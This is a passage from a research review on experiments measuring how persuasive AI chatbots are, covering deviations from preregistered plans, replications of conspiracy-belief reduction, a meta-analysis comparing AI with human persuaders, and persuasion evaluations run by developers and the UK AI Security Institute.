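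The researchers ran one check later than planned. They had promised to confirm, before exporting any outcome data, that people with the most predicted openings received at least twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest. Instead, they ran the check about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. The early look probably made no difference, because the check used only conversation logs and the ratio was 2.4. Canceling the later follow-up survey was a more serious departure, because the researchers lost their registered test of whether the effect of an open conversation lasted.

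Costello and colleagues made larger changes to their registered plan in *Just the Facts*. They registered ten versions of the conversation, but after a pilot they dropped two that used Llama models and left them out of every analysis. Fewer people than expected described a conspiracy theory, so the researchers recruited a second wave and based its size on the effects they had seen in the first.

If researchers test for an effect halfway through data collection and again at the end, and count a significant result from either test, the false alarm rate rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent. That increase is too small to explain the study's clearest finding. When researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell about 7 points less than with the standard instructions (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.4). However, two sentences of that prompt changed between the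 waves. The paper discloses all of this. It also says that the main text relies on statistical methods chosen afterward, and that the registered analyses in the supplement lead to the same conclusions.

For their election experiments, Lin and colleagues preregistered an analysis of how likely Americans were to vote. They also analyzed which candidate Americans would vote for and found a 3.1-point difference for Harris, but they describe that analysis as exploratory and chosen afterward.

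In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that the researchers had run more than 40 statistical models without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will look significant. The referee also said the paper presented exploratory findings about different kinds of voters as if they confirmed a prediction.

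In the final supplement, the researchers label those findings exploratory and add q-values, which estimate the share of false positives among all results at least as strong. For the American vote choices, the q-values are 0.001 or lower, so the number of tests doesn't explain those results. Two other referees reported that the researchers' code reproduced the main findings. But they said they couldn't fully evaluate the simulations supporting the estimate of how much of the effect lasted, and they suggested asking a specialist.

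A registered plan doesn't show how many other studies a team ran and never published. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments, which together suggest that warnings reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect by 48 percent, and states that the team ran no others on the question. Readers have to take this on trust, but few papers include such a statement.

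### Repeating the conspiracy experiments

The finding that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories has replicated well. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and by 1.4 points among those who chatted about something else. That difference of 13 points is close to the differences of 16.8 and 12.3 points in the original study, which used an older model.

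*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two more experiments, with 462 and 1,042 believers. The researchers compared the conversations with an unrelated chat and with a list of information. All 12 differences they had reported as significant remained above zero when they calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted them.

In *AI Trials Observatory*, a review cited by Velez and colleagues, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (2026) report an average reduction in conspiracy beliefs of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The reduction in the GPT-5.2 experiment was 0.88, but part of this gap may come from which standard deviation is used. Researchers usually admit only people who rate their theory at 50 or higher, which narrows the spread of the first ratings. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the standard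 deviation was 15.6 points before the standard conversation and 24.6 afterward. A 13-point difference is 0.83 standard deviations using the first figure and 0.53 using the second.

It is less clear whether warnings matter here. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The experiments on political warnings found a 48 percent reduction, which would be about 5 points here. The two results are barely compatible, though the warnings and subjects differed. In the experiment that found the 1.8-point reduction, each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so the null results are weak evidence that an ingredient doesn't matter.

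The same researchers produced many of these results. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote the original study and *Just the Facts*. They also helped write *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a registered experiment with 955 people that tested whether the AI still reduces these beliefs when participants think it is human. All three worked with Hopkins and colleagues on *Dialogues on Democracy*, about false claims of election fraud, and with Lin and colleagues on their election experiments. Rand also co-authored the British experiments on 707 positions. Kalla, who had studied canvassing for years, worked on the stealth experiment and the comparison of frontier models.

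Experienced teams probably make fewer mistakes, but they also reuse software, screening rules and survey questions, so one mistake can affect several papers. The two experiments in which Nyhan and his students found the same effect therefore add more evidence than two more by the original team would, especially after the expression of concern.

Changing the sample can change the measured effect even when the team and subject stay the same. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. The effects were 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. Among the registered voters in the main experiment, the effect was 0.36. The panel isn't the only possible explanation, because these voters had been answering questions about basic income for weeks, which may have made their views firmer. But researchers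 who recruit from the same panel for every replication could not detect such a difference.

### Does conversation beat a single message?

Argyle and colleagues predicted that it would. They ran two registered experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They compared a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn motivational interview, in which the chatbot drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

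They expected the effects to increase in that order, but the two kinds of message and the direct argument had similar effects. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The effective treatments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points.

In later experiments, conversations had larger estimated effects than single messages. In the British experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the immediate effect of a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had 79 percent of the effect of a conversation, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. That interval is consistent with both the British result and no difference.

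These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a conversation in Argyle and colleagues' experiments moved people 4 points and a message moved them two-thirds as much, or about 2.7 points. The difference would be 1.3 points, and Argyle and colleagues say their experiments couldn't reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 points. They ruled out a large advantage for conversation in points, but not the proportional advantage the British researchers found.

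Conversation probably adds something on the first day, though most of the effect seems to come from the content. The advantage of conversation may not last, since it had nearly vanished after a month in the British data. These results don't show that a message would do as well as a canvasser, who also has to keep someone's attention at the door.

### AI compared with people in seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. Of the 112 papers found, seven met the criteria and provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. Four others would have qualified, but their authors didn't supply the necessary statistics.

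On average, AI was about as persuasive as people, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive any particular chatbot is.

The studies also differed greatly. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two measured how effective people thought a message was instead of whether it changed their minds. Almost half of the participants came from one paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*.

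Hölbling and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. Interaction made no significant difference on its own. When they also accounted for the type of model and the topic, AI did much better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns. The paper also counts five interactive comparisons in one place and four in another, which matters when there are so few.

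The meta-analysis's search ended in May 2025, and AI models have since done much better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited through Prolific did. If answers have a standard deviation of about 28 points, this is roughly 0.29 standard deviations, three times the upper limit of the meta-analysis's confidence interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already concluded in February that AI could influence beliefs at least as well as non-experts in experiments. The average of zero therefore describes older models and mostly short messages, and it shouldn't be used to predict how persuasive current chatbots can be in conversation.

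### When a tested model is no longer available

Researchers can repeat a canvassing experiment by training new volunteers with the old script, but they can't rerun a chatbot after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025, the same month Hackenburg and colleagues first released their results for it.

Others can still repeat the procedure with a newer model, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. A similar effect is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model. If the effect is different, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the difference came from a change in the model or the participants.

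Saved transcripts solve part of this problem, because researchers can show an old message to new people, though they can't continue an old conversation. Models with downloadable weights solve more of it, because anyone can keep a copy. DeepSeek V3.2, the default model in Velez and colleagues' experiment, has downloadable weights, and so do the two Llama models that Costello and colleagues dropped.

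### Tests by developers and the UK AI Security Institute

AI developers test persuasion to learn whether a new model needs more safeguards, often shortly before releasing it. This favors quick tests that they can repeat with every model.

For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument written by a human or an AI model. As a control, some people read arguments against indisputable facts, so any change in their ratings would probably be noise. The researchers chose less polarized topics because people are less likely to have firm views on them. They tested only single messages, so the results don't show how persuasive the models could be in conversation. They published the arguments and ratings.

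OpenAI used quicker methods in its 2024 report on the o1 model. In one, people rated how persuasive the model's replies to r/changemyview posts were compared with users' replies. This measures how persuasive people think a reply is, not whether it changes their minds. In another, the model tried to persuade a second AI model to give it money.

| Test | Who was persuaded | Comparison | Registered plan | What outsiders can obtain |
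|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | People reading one message | Human arguments; arguments against plain facts | None mentioned | Arguments and ratings |
| OpenAI, forum replies, 2024 | Nobody; people rated the replies | Replies by forum users | None mentioned | Summary scores |
| OpenAI, request for money, 2024 | Another AI model | Other OpenAI models | None mentioned | Test code and summary scores |
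| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | People in conversation | Neutral chat; human persuaders | Yes | Data, code and 24 transcripts |

Simulated users are cheap and can't be harmed, but they may not respond as people do. Westwood's survey-taking program reacted almost four times as strongly to one experiment as people had. Before relying on simulated users, a developer would need to show that they produce the same ranking of models as real people do.

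In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties test results to safeguards. It said persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, and that it would address the problem through rules against political manipulation and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. All of these company documents predate the current models.

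The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the contest between AI and human persuaders with outside academics. It used the same procedure to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, a comparison that a developer cannot make by testing only its own models. The researchers registered all four experiments before collecting data and reported departures from their plans in a supplement. They did not register the follow-up survey, which measured how much the effects had faded months later.

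The researchers also published enough data and code to reproduce their results, but only 24 example transcripts. The institute's policy prohibits sharing the rest, because the conversations often contain personal information and someone could use them, together with the data on who changed their mind, to train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but the researchers explain AI's advantage mainly by the number of factual claims it made, and outsiders can't check the software's counts of those claims against the withheld transcripts.
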